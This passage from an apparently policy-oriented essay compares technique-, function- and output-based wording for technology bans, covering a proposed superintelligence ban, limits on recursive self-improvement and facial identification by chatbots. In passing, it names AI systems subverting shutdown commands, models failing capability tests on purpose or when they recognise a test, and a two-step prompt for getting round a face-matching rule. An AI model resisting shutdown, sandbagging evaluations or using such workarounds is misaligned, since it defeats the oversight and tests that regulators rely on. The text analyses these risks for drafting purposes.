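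The bill also outlaws systems with certain "precursor" traits. These probably include "subverting shutdown commands", which Sanders's office gave as an example of "dangerous abilities" in a statement quoted in Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’*. Gizmodo compares the bill's penalties to those for illegally developing nuclear weapons.

In November 2026 the magazine Reason ran a headline claiming that the bill would "criminalize today's AI". The claim has some merit, because the first definition doesn't specify which humans a system has to match. Current models write code, translate and solve mathematical problems better than most people, so a court could find that they match human performance across a broad range of tasks if "human" means an average adult. Today's models would fall short if the standard were the best specialist in every field, but so might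 a far more dangerous system.

"Match or exceed" also sets a lower bar than the statement from Sanders's office, which refers to systems that "surpass human intelligence". Most people would expect a superintelligence to be clearly better than humans, not equal to them. Because the penalties are so severe, a defendant would have good grounds to argue that the law was too vague to give fair warning. A defendant made that argument successfully in 1992 under the American law on drug analogues.

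The bill's stated aim is to stop companies from building "machines humans cannot control", according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office. On that view, it is reasonable for the ban to cover more systems than necessary, because a ban that begins only when a system is clearly beyond human ability might begin too late. The pause on advanced development would end once a regulator had set safety rules. The bill would also direct the government to seek international agreements, which could reduce the risk that development moves abroad.

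The phrase "easily be modified" blocks one way around the ban. A developer might keep a model just below the banned capability level by leaving out a last round of reinforcement learning, and let its customers add it. Under the sponsors' definition, the unfinished model would already be illegal if the missing step was easy. But a regulator would have to decide what counts as easy, and whether giving a model more time to reason is a modification.

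A capability definition also needs tests that can show a model is below the line. Failing a hard test is some evidence of a limit, though the model may have failed on purpose or lacked the right tools. If a model passes every available test, examiners learn only that its limit is higher than those tests can measure. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* says companies already face this problem, because they justify releasing models partly by showing that the risk is below some level. The essay suggests that testers could use unsolved problems. Those would help recognise a system far above human ability, but not one that merely equals it, because most people can't solve them either.

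Timing is a bigger problem for a ban on development than for a ban on release, because developers learn what a model can do mainly by building it, and by then they may have committed the offence. A regulator would probably need earlier signs, such as planned computation or the loss partway through training, which are again proxies for capability.

Because the first definition refers to a "broad range", a company could also avoid it by building separate systems for programming, chemistry and persuasion, each better than any human at one thing. A customer who connected them might get much the same service as from a single system that met the definition. The law could treat connected systems as one, but a company might sell them separately. A system that excelled only at AI research might also fall outside the first definition, even though it could help to build one that met it.

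### Bans on recursive self-improvement

Reason also reported that Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI) a priority for the next Congress. Such a ban would cover a system that excels only at AI research, and inspectors could observe the banned activity in a laboratory. But AI already helps with much of AI development, so the drafters would have to decide how much help to allow.

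A law limiting the use of AI to develop AI could be narrow or wide. To give two invented examples, a narrow law might read, "No developer shall let an AI system retrain or rewrite itself without human approval," while a wide one might read, "No developer shall use AI for a substantial part of the work of building a more capable AI system."

| Research practice | Narrow wording | Wide wording |
| --- | --- | --- |
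| A model retrains itself and nobody approves the change | Covered | Covered |
| A model trains a separate successor and nobody approves it | Not covered, since the successor is another system | Covered |
| AI agents design the next model and a manager approves each training run | Not covered | Covered |
| AI writes most of the training code under researchers' direction | Not covered | Probably covered |
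| A model writes and marks practice problems for its successor | Not covered | Doubtful |
| AI designs faster chips, which the company later uses for training | Not covered | Doubtful |
| AI improves the tools and instructions around a model that stays the same | Doubtful | Covered if the tools count as part of the system |

Developers could comply with the narrow wording without changing much, because the word "itself" leaves out a model that builds a different one, which is the approach most developers would take anyway. The wide wording covers the important cases, but it could also make ordinary programming assistants illegal at AI companies. Read literally, it might also cover the automated searches for good training settings that engineers have used for years.

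Kaplan wants to avoid "recursive self-improvement without human oversight". The effect of a limit based on human involvement would depend on how much of the work people have to do. If people must do a share *h* of the original work at their usual speed, AI can make the whole process at most 1/*h* times as fast, however quickly it does the rest. A rule that reserved 20% of the work for people would limit the speed-up to five times. If people only had to sign a form, which took 0.1% of the original time, the limit would be a thousand times. A ban with an exception for human approval could therefore permit nearly everything it was meant to stop, unless it also specified what the approver must examine and gave them time to do it.

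Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a rule based on time instead. As Faisal describes it, developers would wait a set number of days after training a new internal model that advances the state of the art before using it for AI research. The date is easy to define, and auditors could check it against computer logs. But during the wait, researchers could keep using the previous model, which may be nearly as good. If a new generation normally took 90 days and the wait added 30, a company would go from about four generations a year to three, but only if the older model was of little use in the meantime.

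## How technique-based, function-based and output-based definitions compare

The rules in the nine cases name very different things, from a molecule to the amount of computation in a training run. Each rule leaves another way to get a similar result, but people have not always used it.

| Case | What the rule names | Main substitute | How good the substitute is | Evidence that the rule caused a switch |
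| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US city bans | Face matching | Tracking by clothing and build | About as good for an hour or two, poor over days, supplies no name | Weak, though documents show police asking other agencies for face searches |
| Illinois biometrics act | A list that includes fingerprints and face geometry | Gait, heartbeat and Wi-Fi sensing | Accurate in laboratories, poor in unfamiliar rooms | Weak, since engineers had other reasons to develop them |
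| Britain's planned law | Biometrics, facial recognition and "similar technologies" | Jacket searches, if the strictest conditions apply only to faces | As in American cities | None yet, as the law is not in force |
| EU bans on emotion inference and live identification | Bodily data at work, as the Commission reads it, and live searches by police | Scoring chat messages, searching recordings | Untested for mood. Recordings help to find out who attended a protest but not to stop an attacker | Weak, since both substitutes were common already |
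| Drug laws | Molecules or chemical families | Unlisted drugs | Often close, with unknown risks | Strong for synthetic cannabinoids after China's bans, mixed elsewhere |
| EU ban on sexual deepfakes | Realistic sexual images and recordings made by AI | Underwear pictures | Good enough to humiliate someone | None yet, and most of the largest sites stayed online |
| Developers' rules on naming people | Recognising a face | Inference from posts and backgrounds | Good against people who post a lot, little use with only a face | None, since the experiments tested methods and not users' choices |
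| Removing knowledge from a model | Training texts or a subject | A document in the prompt, or further training | Good if the user has the material | Controlled experiments show that it works, not that users do it |
| Limits on the most capable models | Training computation or prediction loss | Reinforcement learning, distillation, longer reasoning | Good so far | Strong that these methods add ability, weak that any limit prompted them |

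Only the drug cases have many years of counts. Nobody has published comparable figures for police forces, employers or chatbot users, so weak evidence of substitution in those cases may be due to missing records rather than a lack of substitution.

In most of the cases, the substitute existed before the rule. Researchers proposed clothing searches eleven years before Boston's ban, and a Swiss company first made nitazenes in the 1950s. A drafter can therefore learn a lot from what users already do when the technique fails, such as when a suspect hides his face.

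The cases differ most in whether anyone can separate the banned thing from what is still allowed. A chemist can isolate a molecule, and a city can decline to buy a face-matching product. But a general-purpose model has no separate part for recognising jackets that a developer could remove while keeping the model's ability to describe sofas.

### When it pays to settle a rule's content in advance

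Legal theorists distinguish rules from standards. A speed limit of 90 kilometres an hour is a rule, while a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard, because a driver may learn what it required only when a court decides his case. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) argues that rules take more work to write, since the legislature has to settle their content before anyone acts, but less work to use, since drivers, lawyers and judges don't have to work out that content case by case. Rules therefore save work overall when the same question comes up often. People are also more likely to do what the law requires if they can easily find out what that is.

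Suppose a legislature could spend $1 million on studying video searches and writing a detailed rule, or $100,000 on writing a standard. Each decision by a police force then costs $500 under the rule and $5,000 under the standard. The rule saves $4,500 per decision, so it recovers its extra $900,000 after 200 decisions. If forces make 100 decisions a year, the rule has to last two years to break even. If a new technique makes the rule irrelevant after 18 months, the standard would have been cheaper.

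The distinction between technique-based and function-based definitions is separate from the one between rules and standards. Kaplow (2012), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, separates how detailed a law is from when someone supplies that detail. A drug schedule names molecules, which settles in advance what it covers. The American analogue law also starts from named molecules, but leaves a jury to decide whether a new one is "substantially similar". A function-based law can be just as definite as a schedule, for example if it forbids any software that identifies unknown people on video by name.

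Rules written in advance therefore need not be over-inclusive. A legislature that bans video searches for people can include an exception for lost children from the start. The drawback is a longer law that more people have to read and understand.

### The argument over technology-neutral law

Many lawyers hold that a statute should describe what a technology does and never name it. They call such law technology-neutral, which in most debates means function-based. But Reed (2007), in *Taking Sides on Technology Neutrality*, finds that advocates use the term in several different senses. For instance, a law could be neutral in the sense that it treats online and offline conduct alike, yet still name particular devices.

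Koops (2006), in *Should ICT Regulation Be Technology-Neutral?*, describes a trade-off between abstract wording, which lasts longer, and concrete wording, which tells people more clearly what they may do. The right balance depends partly on how fast the technology is changing and how urgently people need certainty. These factors conflict for clothing trackers, because the products change every year but police need to know now whether they may use them.

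In a 2010 symposium issue of the Texas Law Review, *Law at the Intersection of National Security, Privacy, and Technology*, Paul Ohm, then a law professor at the University of Colorado, argued against the general preference for neutrality. He wrote about surveillance by the American government and began with the best case for neutrality.

That case rested largely on the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, which treated calls carried by wire differently from calls carried by radio. By the 2000s, most international calls travelled through fibre-optic cables. American intelligence officers therefore faced significant hurdles if a foreigner's call went by cable and almost none if it went by satellite. Officials called this arbitrary and said Congress could not be expected to predict the future of telecommunications. In 2008 Congress dropped the distinction for foreign targets.

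Ohm replied that some differences between technologies matter. A laptop holds far more of someone's private life than a pad of paper, so a border rule that treats them alike may be a bad one. The history behind the 2008 change was also disputed. David Kris, who later ran the Justice Department's national security division, found that cables as well as satellites had carried large numbers of overseas calls in 1978. Congress might have had a good reason for the original distinction, and Ohm suspected that its attachment to neutrality had kept it from investigating.

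He also argued that technology-neutral laws avoid covering too little by covering too much. A 1994 statute, for example, required telecommunications carriers to build networks that police could wiretap. Congress was worried about digital telephone switches and hardly discussed the internet. Because the wording was neutral, regulators could extend the requirement to broadband and internet calls in 2005, over the objections of universities and libraries.

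Ohm's main argument for naming a technology in a law is that the law then expires when people stop using the technology, which he calls a technology sunset. An American statute once covered devices that record the numbers dialled on a telephone line. In 2001 Congress rewrote the definition to cover all "dialing, routing, addressing, or signaling information". If Congress had kept the old definition, officials who wanted similar data from the internet would have had to explain the new technique to Congress and ask for permission.

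A technology sunset helps the public when the law is a permission, because the police have to go back to the legislature once it lapses. It harms the public when the law is a ban, because the police can carry on once a new technique replaces the old one, and their critics have to ask the legislature for a new ban. Ohm answers that a broader rule should apply wherever the specific one stops. For American surveillance, that is usually the constitutional protection against unreasonable searches, which he considers unclear enough to make government lawyers cautious. He concedes that such background rules have to be technology-neutral.

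San Francisco has a background rule of this kind, because its departments need approval for surveillance tools in general, including those the face ban doesn't cover. An Illinois company that uses gait recognition to sign in its workers faces no equivalent requirement under the state's biometrics act. Ohm's argument therefore supports a technique-based ban much better in San Francisco than in Illinois.

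Supporters of neutrality can reply that it stops people from using technology to escape the law. Orin Kerr, another American law professor, made this argument about criminals when defending the third-party doctrine, under which people lose constitutional protection for information they hand to someone else, such as a telephone company. A Cato Institute commentary that disagrees with Kerr summarises his point as preventing criminals from using technology to upset the balance between security and privacy. The same reasoning applies to a police force that replaces a banned face search with a jacket search.

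Neutral wording also carries a long-term risk, because its effect can change as the world does. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) gives the example of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Congress passed it in 1986 to stop hackers from breaking into government systems, and in 1996 extended it to practically every machine connected to the internet. The act forbids anyone to exceed "authorized access". Once office computers were common, prosecutors could argue that an employee who checked social media against her employer's policy was a criminal. The Supreme Court rejected that reading in 2021, by six votes to three. The narrower reading protected ordinary workers, but it also cleared the defendant, a police officer who had misused a police database by looking up a number plate for personal reasons.

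Dickinson blames lawmakers for reacting to each new technology with a new statute. He would rely mostly on older, general law, such as fraud and contract law, and let judges adapt it. But the wording that caused the trouble in his example was itself general, so the example is also a warning about function-based definitions. Older law also has a practical weakness here, because someone followed through a city by a clothing tracker will probably never find out and so can't sue.

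Judges can sometimes interpret a narrowly worded law to cover something it doesn't name. Leenes, a Dutch scholar of technology regulation, describes how the Supreme Court of the Netherlands had to decide whether electricity could be stolen. The court looked at the provision's purpose, which was to protect people's assets, and reasoned that electricity qualified because it has value and people can control, transfer and accumulate it. This kind of interpretation has limits. A court could perhaps treat a scan of someone's ears as a scan of the face, but not a search for a jacket.

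Courts can also undo a law's neutrality between technologies. American copyright law aims to treat old and new technologies equally, and the scholar Brad Greenberg has criticised the results. *Improving Technology Neutrality Through Compulsory Licensing*, a reply to Greenberg, attributes some of the errors to judges who did not stick to the neutral approach.

### What legislatures have banned, and how they would know

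Schwab and colleagues found 127 prohibitions in twenty jurisdictions. Most concern uses, while 24 concern capabilities and 13 concern outcomes. A ban on a use requires someone to watch what people do with a system. A ban on a capability requires tests before release. A ban on an outcome depends on reports of harm and on making someone liable for it.

About half of the bans on uses are binding, and about half name a way to detect a breach. Among bans on capabilities, about a fifth are binding and about two fifths name a way to detect a breach. Ten of the 24 capability bans come from the United Arab Emirates, whose AI rules are nearly all non-binding. This accounts for much of the difference, so the difference isn't evidence that capability bans are inherently weak.

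Detection is a problem for every type. In 56% of the prohibitions, nothing in the text specifies who would notice a breach. Most of the others rely on the regulated company or agency to monitor itself, or don't specify who is responsible. By the survey's percentages, only about eight of the 127 name an outside monitor. Absolute bans specify a means of detection less often than conditional ones, and 27 of the 39 name none. Schwab and colleagues explain that absolute bans tend to appear in criminal statutes and ethics charters, which rely on complaints and ordinary policing, while conditional bans are usually part of a system that already has inspectors.

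The evaluation and incident-reporting rules that capability and outcome bans need are also weak. The survey found 136 provisions on evaluating AI systems, but only six are in binding law, and only two of those six bind model developers. Ninety of the 136 provide for self-assessment. Ten of the twenty jurisdictions impose no duty of their own to report serious incidents, and only three reporting provisions in the sample set both a deadline and a consequence for missing it.

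No prohibition states the capability level at which it starts to apply. Governments also describe the same danger in different terms. To address the loss of human control over AI, Emirati ethics documents forbid systems to hurt or deceive people autonomously. New South Wales, in Australia, calls for limits on self-replication and an immediate off switch. India calls for human approval of critical actions, and a European code of practice requires developers not to proceed in some circumstances. A system could meet the New South Wales wording and still deceive people.

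These figures cover only the text of the rules. In practice, a regulator may monitor a ban even if its text doesn't mention monitoring. The survey also excludes military and national security rules.

### One ban in three drafts

Suppose a legislature wants to stop people from using general-purpose models to find out who a stranger on camera is, or to follow him around. It doesn't want to stop searches for lost children or descriptions of pictures for blind users. Its lawyers produce three drafts, all of which bind the model's provider and treat still pictures as footage:

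- Technique-based: "No provider shall let its model compare a face in footage with other images of faces."
- Function-based: "No provider shall let its model identify a person in footage, or find that person in other footage, by any means."
- Output-based: "No provider shall let its model give a user the name, address or contact details of a person in footage."

| What the user wants from the model | Technique-based | Function-based | Output-based |
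| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Face matching: which of these named employees is the man at my door? | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Gait matching: the same question, with his face hidden and named clips of employees walking | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| Clothing tracking: which of these 40 clips show the man in the red jacket? | Missed | Caught | Missed |
| Background and posts: who is she, given the café sign behind her and public posts about that evening? | Missed | Caught | Caught |
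| Lost child: where in the station's footage is the girl in her parents' photograph? | Wrongly caught | Wrongly caught | Allowed |
| Blind user: what does this picture of a conference show? | Allowed | Allowed, but wrongly caught if the reply includes a name badge | Allowed, but wrongly caught if the reply includes a name badge |

The face draft does worst. It misses most of the unwanted uses and still blocks the search for the child, because station staff would match her face. It is also easy to get round. A user could ask the model to describe the stranger's face in writing, then start a new conversation and ask which employee's photograph fits the description. The provider could argue that the model had compared words with a picture rather than two faces.

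Apart from the name badge, the function draft's only error is blocking the search for the child, and the output draft's only error is missing clothing tracking. Adding "or a record of the person's movements" to the output draft would cover clothing tracking, but it would also cover the search for the child, because the reply to the station staff is a time and a platform. Following a man in a red jacket and finding a girl in a yellow coat are the same operation and produce the same kind of answer, so no description of the technique, function or output can separate them. They differ in who is searching and why, so the law has to mention one or the other.

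The output draft also has a loophole. A model could leave out the stranger's name and reply with a link to their profile page, where the user can read it. If the lawyers add "or anything that reveals who the person is", the output draft becomes nearly the same as the function draft.

All three drafts use the words "let its model", so they cover what a provider permits. If the function draft instead barred providers from supplying a model "able to" identify or find a person, it would outlaw practically every model that accepts pictures, including one used to describe pictures to a blind user. A model that can describe the clothes in that user's picture can also pick out the same clothes in 40 clips. For a general-purpose model, a ban on the function is workable only if it applies to uses, or if it allows the ability but requires safeguards, as the European Union does for sexual deepfakes.

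### Inspection, tests and observed outputs

Each draft also requires different evidence. Under the face draft, an inspector of an ordinary face-matching product can look for the matching program and its gallery of stored faces. In a general-purpose model, one network handles faces, jackets and street signs, so there may be no separate matching program. The inspector would have to rely on training records, the provider's standing instructions to the model and logs of what the model did.

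Logs would also help prove a breach of the function draft, but reading them means reading users' private conversations. A breach of the output draft is simpler to prove at first, because a regulator can send the model test pictures and keep the replies without access to its inner workings. But a reply with a name in it is not always a breach in spirit, since the user may have typed the name. Victims will seldom bring evidence either, because a woman may come across a fake nude of herself but won't see the chatbot's reply that gave a stalker her address.

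If a law bans the ability to identify people, the regulator needs capability tests. A single test can prove that a model has an ability, provided the model didn't succeed by luck. Failures prove much less. Suppose a model would identify a stranger in a share *p* of attempts. The chance that it fails *n* independent attempts in a row is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* at 1% and *n* at 300, this comes to about 5%. A tester who sees 300 failures and no successes can therefore say, with 95% confidence, only that the success rate is below about 1%. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit is 3/*n*. If users make a million such requests a month, a 1% success rate would mean 10,000 identifications. A user who can recognise the right answer could also keep trying, and would have an 87% chance of getting it within 200 attempts.

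That calculation assumes that users ask in the same way as the tester. They may instead find a better method, add a document or connect a search engine. Researchers more than doubled the share of photographs that GPT-5-mini located to within a kilometre by using a more elaborate method. A model may also fail a test only because it refuses, or do badly on purpose if it recognises the test.

Testers can reduce these doubts by varying the questions, supplying tools and training a copy of the model on the task to see how quickly it learns. This takes time and access, but according to Schwab and colleagues, outside evaluators who test models before release report that developers give them inconsistent access and days instead of weeks to do the work.

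Testing cannot prove that a model lacks an ability, so no developer could comply with a law that required such proof. The law could instead specify how hard testers must try and what result counts as a pass. For example, it might require that five specialists with full access to the model and four weeks to work be unable to make it name more than 1% of the people in a secret set of pictures. Developers could then plan for the test and courts could apply it. But the test result would only be a proxy for the ability, and a developer might train its model to do badly on pictures of that kind.

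### Joining a functional core to examples, exemptions and updates

The legislature could also combine the drafts. Koops recommends mixing abstract and concrete rules and reviewing them periodically. For footage of strangers, a hybrid might read:

"No provider shall let its model identify a person in footage, or follow that person through other footage, by any means. Examples include comparing faces or ways of walking, matching clothes, and combining the background of a picture with online posts. The ban does not apply to searches for missing people by approved organisations, or to reading out text visible in the footage. The regulator may add examples, and may also add exemptions, which end after two years unless the legislature renews them."

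This bans all four unwanted uses and allows both of the wanted ones, but it still bans some harmless uses. For example, a mother who uploads her own video of a fairground and asks a chatbot to find her son in the crowd would be covered by the ban because she is not an approved organisation. If the law exempted all parents, a stalker could evade the ban by claiming to be one.

The examples give certainty to people who would struggle with the general wording. *Technology Neutrality in Internet, Telecoms and Data Protection Regulation* (2015) makes this point about standards that specify a result and leave the method open. Small companies in particular may not know which technologies will satisfy such a standard, so some regulations list a few that do. In a ban, the examples would instead show what is forbidden.

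A list of examples can also narrow the general words before it, if judges decide that the ban covers only things like the examples. Judges don't always do so. The American hacking statute defines a computer as an "electronic, magnetic, optical, electrochemical, or other high speed data processing device", and a federal appeals court read that to include every mobile phone and iPod. A drafter can make a wide reading more likely by choosing examples that have little in common. If the list includes both a face and a café sign, for instance, it would be hard to argue that it covers only parts of the body.

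The law could attach lighter conditions to some uses instead of exempting them completely. JUSTICE proposed this for British police. Its proposal covers a broad range of functions and increases oversight with the risk, so live biometric searches would need independent approval beforehand, and methods without scientific validity would be unlawful. Under this kind of scheme, station staff might only have to record that they had searched for a lost child. The scheme suits police forces better than chatbot users, because no regulator could supervise those users one by one.

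A power to update a definition is useful only if someone uses it. Dickinson describes how American agencies have become slow to revise their rules because each revision requires extensive analysis and is likely to be challenged in court. Such updates are usually made in binding regulations under a statute, but only six of the 101 instruments in the twenty-jurisdiction survey were of that kind. A power to update can also narrow a law's scope. South Korea's AI statute exempts systems used solely for defence or national security, and those systems are to be specified by presidential decree.

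That is a version of Ohm's worry that neutral laws give the executive too much power, and the two-year limit on exemptions partly addresses it. If the regulator and the legislature do nothing, the exemption expires and the full ban applies again, so anyone who wants to keep the exemption has to argue for it again. This makes the ban work like the expiring permissions that Ohm favours. The drawback is that a useful exemption could lapse through neglect. If the regulator exempted parents' own videos and the legislature was too busy to renew the exemption, the mother at the fairground would lose her search again after two years.
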